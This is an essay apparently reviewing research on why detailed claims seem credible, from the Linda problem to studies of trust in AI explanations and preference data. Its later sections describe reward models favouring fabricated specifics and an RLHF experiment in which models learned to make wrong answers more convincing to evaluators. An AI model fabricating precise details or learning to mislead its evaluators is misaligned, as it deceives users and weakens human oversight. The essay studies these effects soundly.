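Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description, 50 of them are bank tellers, and 40 of those 50 are active feminists. The probability of "bank teller" is 5% and that of "feminist bank teller" is 4%. If all 50 were feminists, the two would be equal, but the longer description could never be more probable. Further details widen the gap. If a story has five details, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has a 59% chance of being true.

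Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how probable a description is by how closely it resembles Linda, and a feminist bank teller resembles her more than a bank teller does. If they are right, a detail makes a description seem more probable only if it fits her, so adding that Linda collects hunting rifles should make it seem less probable.

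Critics have questioned whether the respondents were making a mistake, since some may have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist". The second option would then be the right choice, by 40 women to 10. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* replies with another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which each group of forecasters saw only one statement. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and gave the higher figure. The first group's statement didn't mention an invasion, so they had no reason to exclude one.

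Even so, the second group might not have reasoned badly. The invasion gave them a cause for the break in relations, and the first group may not have thought of one. If so, the mistake was the first group's estimate, which was too low. Either way, the added detail made an event seem more probable by explaining how it could happen, which supports the idea that people judge events more probable when they can easily imagine them.

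The word "probable" is also ambiguous, because in everyday speech it can mean something like "plausible". Far fewer people commit the fallacy when asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. Other psychologists think that "how many" is less ambiguous than "probable".

Dorst and Mandelkern offer a further reply in a summary of their paper "Good Guesses" on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2022). They argue that respondents want to give a good guess. As a guess about where someone will study, "Yale" is more useful than "Yale, Stanford or NYU", although the longer list is more likely to contain the right answer. If people choose "feminist bank teller" for the same reason, they prefer it as an answer but don't necessarily think it more probable.

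The rule also doesn't forbid a listener from trusting a detailed *speaker*, who may be specific because she knows Linda.

### Preferring a narrow estimate

Informativeness also explains why people who knew that the United Nations had 159 members still preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300". Yaniv and Foster measure the error of an estimate relative to the precision it claims:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{|t - m|}{g}$$

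Here $t$ is the true value, $m$ is the middle of the estimate and $g$ is its width. The narrow estimate has a normalised error of 14/10, or 1.4, and the wide one has 16/250, or about 0.06. By this measure the wide estimate is far more accurate. To explain why people reject it, Yaniv and Foster add a second term that increases with the width, and assume that people prefer the estimate with the lower sum of the two terms. They found support for this additive model in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference.

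The United Nations example does not test informativeness alone, though. The midpoint of the narrow estimate (145) is slightly closer to 159 than the midpoint of the wide one (175), so someone who compared only the midpoints would also have chosen the narrow estimate.

An earlier experiment measured trust in the person giving the estimate. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) asked people to imagine they were senators whose aides had estimated federal spending on education. One aide said $20–40 billion and the other said $18–20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. People chose which aide they would rather consult in future, and the trade-off model predicted their preferences across a series of such pairs. In this task, giving a narrow range that missed the true figure could improve an aide's reputation as a source.

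A listener may also infer from a claim's precision how large an error the speaker expects. Someone who arrives at 5:15 seems later if they promised to come at "5:00" than if they promised "fivish". In Yaniv and Foster's 1997 experiments, people's wider estimates tended to have larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. Part of this correlation may come from the mix of questions, because quantities with large values allow both wide estimates and large errors.

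Precision was much less reliable as a sign of certainty. When Yaniv and Foster asked for ranges that had a 95% chance of containing the answer, only 43% of the ranges contained it. The median respondent would have had to make the ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. A listener who took a narrow range to mean that the speaker was nearly certain to be right would have been badly misled. But these experiments measured how speakers use precision, not how much confidence listeners infer from it.

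Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer questions and found that they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, especially on subjects they knew poorly. On those subjects, an answer vague enough to be safely correct would have been too vague to be useful. When the experimenters allowed it, some people said "don't know" instead. Tests that reward guessing put similar pressure on language models to give precise answers despite low confidence.

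### Concrete wording without more detail

Concrete language might make a claim more believable by making it easier to picture. Hansen and Wänke (2010), in *Truth from language and truth from fit*, tested this with pairs of trivia statements that had the same content. In one pair, the concrete version said that the poet C. Dickens "wrote" the play *Miss Sara Sampson*, and the abstract version said that the play "is by" him. (Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote it.) The 46 participants rated the concrete versions as more likely to be true. The average difference between a participant's ratings of the two kinds of statement was 0.48 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants.

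The effect almost disappeared in larger samples. In 2019, *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, by Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, repeated the experiment with a published plan and advice from one of the original researchers. It found effects of 0.08 among 246 students and 0.11 among 220 people online, neither statistically significant. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated concrete statements 3.57 on average and abstract ones 3.54. Any real effect is probably too small to matter to someone reading a single answer.

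This replication suggests that a concrete verb does little to make a claim more convincing unless it comes with new information. Both versions of each statement contained the same facts, so the replication doesn't show that added detail is harmless.

Ease of reading may have a small effect of its own. *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* reports an experiment in which participants judged trivia claims attributed to people with easy or difficult names. They judged 62% of true claims and 49% of false ones to be true when the name was easy to pronounce, and 54% and 45% when it was difficult. From these averages, $d'$ is about 0.33 with easy names and 0.23 with difficult ones, and $c$ is about −0.14 with easy names and 0.01 with difficult ones. Easy names thus made people more willing to accept claims in general, but there was no sign that they made people worse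 at telling true from false. Every claim had a name attached, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding one.

Research on consumers is less consistent, and much of it measures something other than belief. *When it Pays to be Clear*, by van Horen, Wänke and Mussweiler, found in four studies that people who felt uncertain were more attracted to products with concrete advertisements than to those with abstract ones. *Want to convince?* (2010), by Schellekens, Verlegh and Smidts, found nearly the opposite for word of mouth, with consumers generally responding better when other consumers described a product in abstract terms. A sentence such as "it's a great razor" is vaguer than a description of one smooth shave, but it makes a broader recommendation.

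### When detail persuades

In these studies, detail had its largest effects when people used it to judge a source and had little other information. Mock jurors responded strongly when one witness remembered what the other could not, and the evaluators who knew least about a subject gave the most credit for false details. Detail had no measurable effect in Jones's experiment, where jurors had other information about the witness's memory. Concrete wording had little effect when it added no facts that people could use to judge the source.

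There is therefore better evidence that people believe a detailed claim because they assume its source remembers the event or is an expert than because the detail is vivid. The Linda problem shows that a detail that fits can also make a claim seem more likely when it has no source, though some respondents may have simply preferred the more informative option. That preference mostly explains why people favored narrow estimates, since they already knew the true answer.

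The invented reply meets several of these conditions. A reader who doesn't know the literature on human judgment can't check the authors from memory, and a volume and page range suggest that the writer has the paper at hand. Tversky and Kahneman also fit the subject, much as feminism fits Linda's description. A psychologist who knew the paper would immediately notice the wrong names, but would have had less reason to ask.

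## Do people judging AI answers take detail for accuracy?

Jurors and other evaluators seemed to trust detail mainly because they took it as a sign of memory or expertise. A chatbot has no memory of witnessing events, but people may still infer from a precise answer that it knows the subject. Researchers have tested this with answers written by language models, but most of their experiments add an entire explanation or change its length, so they can't isolate the effect of exact names and dates. Several include both right and wrong answers, so researchers can estimate discriminability ($d'$) and the decision criterion ($c$).

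### More citations, facts and statistics

Wu and colleagues came closest to varying only the level of detail. They showed 304 American adults 24 AI replies each, half about factual claims and half about opinions. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after reading each reply. One low-detail reply named Rio de Janeiro as the host of the 2016 Olympics and cited Encyclopaedia Britannica. High-detail replies gave more facts, statistics and citations.

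When replies were highly detailed, the odds that participants changed sides were about 2.4 times as high, and beliefs moved 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. Both estimates are for replies with a hedged tone, the baseline in the statistical model, but the effect of detail did not differ significantly between tones. Across all tones, high detail probably moved beliefs about three points further on average. (The paper reports an average shift of 11.6 points for both levels of detail, but its other averages imply that one of the two figures should be about 14.7.) Tone mattered at least as much, since neutral replies moved beliefs 5.8 points further than hedged ones.

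Wu and colleagues report no control for length, and replies with more facts and citations would normally be longer, so length may explain part of the effect. Every factual reply was correct, so participants who trusted the detailed replies more were right to do so, and the results can't separate sensitivity ($d'$) from response bias ($c$). They also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual task. Because the AI's replies on that task were all correct, these were people who had often disagreed with it.

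### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them incorrectly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The explanation for the correct answer about Brazil gave the populations of the country (213 million) and the continent (440 million), and the resulting share (48%).

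The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with Theta. The values of $d'$ and $c$ are estimates from these averages.

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

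Two values of $d'$ are negative because people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

Explanations made people more inclined to agree with Theta, lowering $c$ by about 0.25 with or without sources, but had little effect on $d'$, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations of correct answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong ones 5.51.

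Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

The explanations added length, reasoning and exact figures together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of specificity. Kim and colleagues also got the false explanations by asking ChatGPT to explain why a wrong answer was correct, and its ordinary mistakes may be more or less convincing.

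### Wrong answers that are just as specific

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to check details that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were false, and the researchers edited these to match the correct ones in format and specificity, so that participants could not identify them by their level of detail. One correct answer was that leaving food out for predators had reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. Its false counterpart was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

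One group of participants could read the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer. The paper reports overall accuracy and how often each group accepted answers. These figures and the 30% error rate give the approximate results below.

| Participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
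|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

All three groups were about equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but the group that read explanations accepted far more of both. The explanation group's overall accuracy was 80.8%, not significantly below the 85.7% of the group with the whole article, even though it missed more than twice as many errors. Acceptance rates differed more for lists and summaries than for simple facts such as a location.

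Some of this trust was reasonable given what participants knew. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually instructed that model to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a false one. The experiment therefore tests trust in an apparent second opinion as well as in explanatory detail.

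People who had the article or the relevant paragraphs rejected most of the false answers, even though those answers gave exact percentages.

### When an explanation is only longer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on length. In its second experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was correct. The answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Depending on the model, the median long explanation had 64 to 115 words and the median short one 24 to 34. The researchers varied the expressed confidence separately.

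People rated answers as more likely to be right when the explanations were longer. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance was 54% for long explanations and 57% for the bare statements, compared with 50% for guessing. These results correspond to $d'$ values of about 0.14 and 0.25 if the ratings follow bell curves. The statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

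The participants gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting answers. If they had accepted every answer above a fixed probability, longer explanations would have changed $c$, leading them to accept more answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

This experiment controls for tone but not content. The researchers told the model to use as few words as possible in the short explanations, so the long ones contained more reasoning as well as more words. In the published example, a physics question about two colliding carts, the longer version describes the collision but adds no names, dates or references. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the kind of detail in the invented reply about human estimates.

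Part of the problem was that the explanations left out useful information. The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right from wrong with scores of about 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' default explanations scored about 60%. In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, people's ratings separated right from wrong answers better when an explanation's tone matched the model's internal probability. Readers can evidently use a sign of uncertainty when it reflects the model's chance of being right.

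### Arguments on both sides

If an explanation persuades people partly because it presents only one side, an opposing argument might protect them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims written to be hard to check. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim and its explanation. Another group saw one explanation of why the claim was true and one of why it was false.

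When ChatGPT's single explanation was correct, people judged the claim correctly 87% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so only 35% of the time, while people without help were right about the same claims 49% of the time. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had gotten wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims it had gotten right. Because ChatGPT was right on about 78% of the claims, overall accuracy with two-sided explanations would be about 69%, below the 74% that people reached with single explanations.

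One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. He ranked fifth. When ChatGPT argued for the claim, it gave his correct number of wins and the years he managed the New York Yankees, but repeated the false ranking. When it argued against the claim, it corrected the ranking. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell from two equally specific explanations which ranking was right, and some participants chose the false one.

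*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the same remedy on difficult science and mathematics problems. The 125 participants had finished high school but could seldom have solved the problems themselves. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the solution. The others also saw an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's written reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning.

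Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of answers a person judged correct that were really wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

The false-trust rate depends on how many of the answers are wrong. In the two-sided group, it was 40.9% when half the answers were wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, it would have been about 7%.

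The next table compares the two experiments. For Si and colleagues' experiment, "accepted" means a person's judgment matched the verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation, even if the person saw the two-sided version.

| Experiment and explanation | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: one side | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Si and colleagues: both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
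| Palod and colleagues: none | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Palod and colleagues: one side | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Palod and colleagues: both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Palod and colleagues: written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Palod and colleagues: summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |

In both experiments, the second argument mainly raised $c$. It made people less willing to agree with the AI but hardly improved their ability to tell when it was wrong. This can still be worthwhile if accepting a false answer is worse than rejecting a true one.

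Palod and colleagues interpret their results differently, but their figures don't support that interpretation well. They conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the group with no explanation had the highest false-trust rate (47.3%), and the group with written reasoning judged as accurately as the two-sided group (60.4%). One-sided explanations slightly increased acceptance of wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers much more.

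Each group made only about 200 judgments, though. The gap between the least accurate group (53.8%) and the two most accurate is slightly larger than its standard error, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample. Neither experiment isolates the effect of specificity, because the explanations also differ in length and reasoning.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind. People who found the written reasoning helpful accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

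### Contradictions and sources

Readers catch some errors, especially when an explanation contradicts itself. Three of the twelve false explanations in a study by Kim and colleagues did this. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 70% of the answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The two kinds of explanation accompanied different questions, which may account for part of the gap.

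Si and colleagues found the same behavior when they read participants' reasons. Among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation and correctly rejected it, 41% of the reasons mentioned a contradiction. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that the politician Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. The extra detail helped readers because they could compare it with the verdict. That comparison couldn't have helped them with the invented reply, because its false authors are consistent with everything else in it.

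Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer such errors to notice, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped more than explanations. Adding links to a bare answer raised $d'$ by almost 0.5 and barely changed $c$. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available.

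| | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 |
| Links, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |
| Links, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |

Participants chose whether to click, so the difference between the last two rows may be partly because more careful people clicked. Still, the pages were real and mostly accurate, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. Even participants who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

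Adding links also made Theta's wrong answers seem better justified. When it gave no explanation, links raised the average justification rating of those answers from 2.81 to 3.90. Participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. An experiment with fabricated or irrelevant references might therefore have produced a different result.

Showing the source text removes the need to click. Si and colleagues gave one group ten relevant passages from Wikipedia. Their $d'$, calculated as in the table above, was 0.91, and $c$ was −0.35. When another group also saw ChatGPT's explanation, $d'$ was about the same (0.95), but $c$ fell to −0.65, so the explanation again made people more willing to agree. People took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation alone, but the faster method carried a greater risk of accepting an error.

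### What knowledge and experience change

Bower and colleagues found that people with more knowledge gave less credit for false specifics, so people who know the subject should be harder to mislead. For AI answers, the evidence depends on how researchers measure knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic. Those who expected to score above 50% were not detectably better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones than those who did not (60.0% versus 57.9%, where guessing gives 50%).

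Palod and colleagues instead asked participants what they knew about each problem. Those who claimed to know the answer right away had to write it down before they saw the AI's. Depending on the explanation, 21% to 33% of the AI answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 44% to 54% for people who did not know how to solve the problem. Among those who claimed to know the answer, the group that saw no explanation judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly, slightly more than any group that saw one. There were few such cases, and they may have involved easier problems.

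Knowing the particular fact therefore seems to protect people more than general confidence in a subject. Mistaken beliefs can have the opposite effect. When people in the study by Si and colleagues rejected a correct explanation, 46% of their reasons involved personal knowledge or guessing. One participant recalled a tour of Alcatraz that seemed to confirm a false claim about a music room for prisoners.

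Experience with an assistant also seems to help only when people learn whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People apparently could not tell from the conversations alone which model to trust.

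The conversations were much more persuasive than a bare hint that named an answer, but they also added length, reasoning and social pressure. The assistant gained an advantage from arguing for the truth only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. This fits other evidence that people need some independent knowledge to benefit from what an AI tells them.

### Why opinions are different

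Many studies of AI persuasion measure political opinions, which have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can't count a change of mind as a hit or a false alarm, or calculate $d'$ and $c$. A person who changes their view of a tax after learning new facts may be reasoning well, but a chatbot can choose true facts that favour only one side. Someone else may believe every fact the chatbot gives and keep the same opinion because they care about different consequences.

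Wu and colleagues found that AI replies moved people's beliefs by an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. The comparison can't show how readily people accept false facts, because the AI never gave any.

The largest study of AI's effect on opinions suggests that an AI is more persuasive when it supplies more information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models followed one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, make moral appeals or provide facts and evidence.

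The researchers measured information density by counting the checkable factual claims in each conversation. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Despite its name, the measure is a total, so a longer conversation can score higher without containing more claims per sentence. It also counts vague and exact claims equally, as long as they are checkable.

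Models told to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, the density of claims and persuasion had an average correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Squaring the correlation suggests that density accounted for about 58% of the variation between strategies, but this is very uncertain because the interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

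Another result suggests that density explains only part of the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds and used it to choose replies from openly available models. Choosing replies this way added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The researchers also didn't assign models a fixed number of claims, so the instruction to provide information may have changed the quality of the arguments as well as the number of claims.

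The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate overall, so in these conversations, a greater number of checkable claims was not a sign of greater accuracy. This doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones, because a model that has to supply more facts may run out of reliable ones while listeners respond to the total number.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests quantity more directly. When the researchers limited how much the AI could write, it lost its advantage over expert human persuaders. Humans who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the pattern is not limited to AI. However, the limit reduced both length and the number of claims, and separating their effects would require an experiment that held length constant.

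## Do preference data reward detail, and does training on them make errors more convincing?

People often accept an AI answer more readily when it comes with an explanation, even if the answer is wrong. Developers give raters the slightly different task of choosing the better of two answers. They then train models on these choices, so the raters' preferences affect the answers everyone else gets.

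### From choices to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two answers' reward model scores to predict how often raters will choose each one. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' actual choices. If raters choose one answer over the other 60% of the time, its score should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

To see how a feature gains weight, suppose the score is simply $w \times d$, where $d$ is the amount of detail. After each choice, training changes $w$ in proportion to

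$$(1 - P)\,(d_{\text{chosen}} - d_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model had given to the rater's choice. The weight rises if raters choose the more detailed answer more often than the model predicts. Nothing in the expression depends on whether the detail is true. A real reward model is a neural network that learns its own features, but the same principle applies.

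Suppose a painter was born on 9 November 1961. One answer correctly gives "the early 1960s" and the other fabricates "14 March 1962". A quarter of the raters look up the date and choose the correct answer. Of the rest, 80% choose the exact date because it seems more helpful. The fabrication wins 60% of the votes (0.75 × 0.8) and scores 0.41 higher (ln(0.6/0.4)). The correct answer would win a majority only if more than 37.5% of the raters checked.

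The next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can enlarge this difference. A developer trains a chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal trained model multiplies the original odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta s/\beta}$, where $\Delta s$ is the difference in their scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chatbot that originally gave each answer half the time would give the false date 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but it can still turn a preference held by a modest majority of raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

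### How raters treat errors and tone

Raters in this example fail to check for errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared ratings of overall quality with errors that raters were asked to look for. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models. Another group marked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Training on such scores would discourage models from saying "I don't know", as do benchmarks that give no credit for that answer.

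In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to have the models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. They checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, and did so more for assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more in the cautious texts.

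However, the instructions changed more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model listed quantities of gin, berries and sugar in its assertive version but gave no recipe for the drink in its cautious one. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The study is good evidence that the way a model writes affects how many errors raters report, but it can't fully separate the effect of confidence from that of detail. The overall error rates also don't show whether raters were worse at spotting errors in assertive texts or less willing to report them.

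A general impression of quality may also influence judgments of fact. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked a text as less factual when it had been written for a different request, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Citations that support nothing

Citations are a kind of detail that a researcher can check against a source. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models, most of them with web search, and voted for the better answer. They collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks, and answers with more citations tended to win.

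For about 800 conversations, a language model labelled each cited page as supporting the claim it accompanied, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A response's odds of winning were 33% better with a one-unit lead in supporting citations, on the study's normalised scale, and 31% better with the same lead in irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The scale adjusts for how much each count varies, so these figures don't mean that one irrelevant page is worth almost as much as one supporting page. The study is also correlational, so voters may have liked something else about heavily cited answers, such as broader coverage. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered a related topic or differed only subtly from the claim. Still, the result fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which some participants said the presence of sources made an answer more credible.

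People may prefer answers with exact details even when there are no citations. Miroyan and colleagues compared a model that could search the web with the same model without search, in a general chat setting with citations turned off. Neither version had a significant lead across all 544 comparisons, but people preferred the search version for factual look-ups. The researchers attribute this preference to its precise figures, dates and names. Those details came from the web and were presumably also more accurate, so the preference may have been justified.

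### What else wins votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for influential features without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair and had a language model describe the features the autoencoder found. They then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. The table lists features related to specificity or commitment. Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

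| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions without wider social or ethical critique | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details | −25 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct, specific answer | −14 |
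| PRISM | Uncertainty in place of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions in place of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Concrete, actionable suggestions | −1 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement in place of concrete guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 |
| Reddit | No measurements, exact data or external links | +7 |

Raters in several datasets marked down noncommittal answers, but their preference for concrete answers was less consistent. It was strong in Community Alignment, whose raters often asked for practical advice, and absent in PRISM, where many conversations were about contentious topics such as abortion and religion. On Reddit, where the raters are people voting on comments, exact data may even have been a disadvantage.

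The largest effect in the table also combines two qualities, concreteness and a lack of digressions. More importantly, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their method was unlikely to detect correctness. Their results therefore describe what people want from advice and discussion, and can't show whether raters would choose a false date over a correct decade.

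Reward models don't always learn to prefer specific answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found some that favoured vague answers, and these models disagreed with the majority of raters in more than half of the comparisons involving vagueness. The researchers suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less often because they are harder to prove false. Preference data could thus reward both vagueness and fabricated precision because raters miss the faults in each.

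To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer was a deliberately vague rewrite. The models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. But these pairs penalise vagueness whether or not the specific answer is true. Applied to factual questions, the method could teach a reward model to prefer "14 March 1962" to "the early 1960s".

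### What style control leaves in

Leaderboards that rank models by public votes have a similar difficulty, because a model could rise by writing longer answers with more headings and lists. A common correction, often called style control, adds these differences to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta \cdot x)}}$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $x$ lists the differences in length and formatting between their answers, and $\beta$ now stands for the weight of each difference. Fitting the strengths and weights together estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

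Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are always one unit longer on the normalised scale. Miroyan and colleagues estimated a weight of about 0.33 for length. Subtracting this leaves a lead of about 0.07, so we would expect A to win only 52% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

The correction covers only the features the analyst includes. Suppose one model gives a false date, "14 March 1962", and another says "the early 1960s". Both phrases have three words and no formatting, so $x$ is zero and any votes for the false date count towards the strength of the model that gave it. In their feature analysis, Movva and colleagues controlled for length and still found strong preferences about concreteness.

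An analyst could add the number of dates, names and figures to $x$, but this would also remove credit for accurate detail, which a more knowledgeable model can supply more often. To remove only the advantage of false details, the analyst would have to find out which ones are false. Even then, correcting the leaderboard would not change the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes could still learn the original preference.

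### An experiment on training and persuasion

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to catch. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each, small even for 2024. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

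For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators, all native English speakers who had done similar work, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments. In the table, the error rate covers all outputs, while the last column covers only questions or problems that the model got wrong both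 before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

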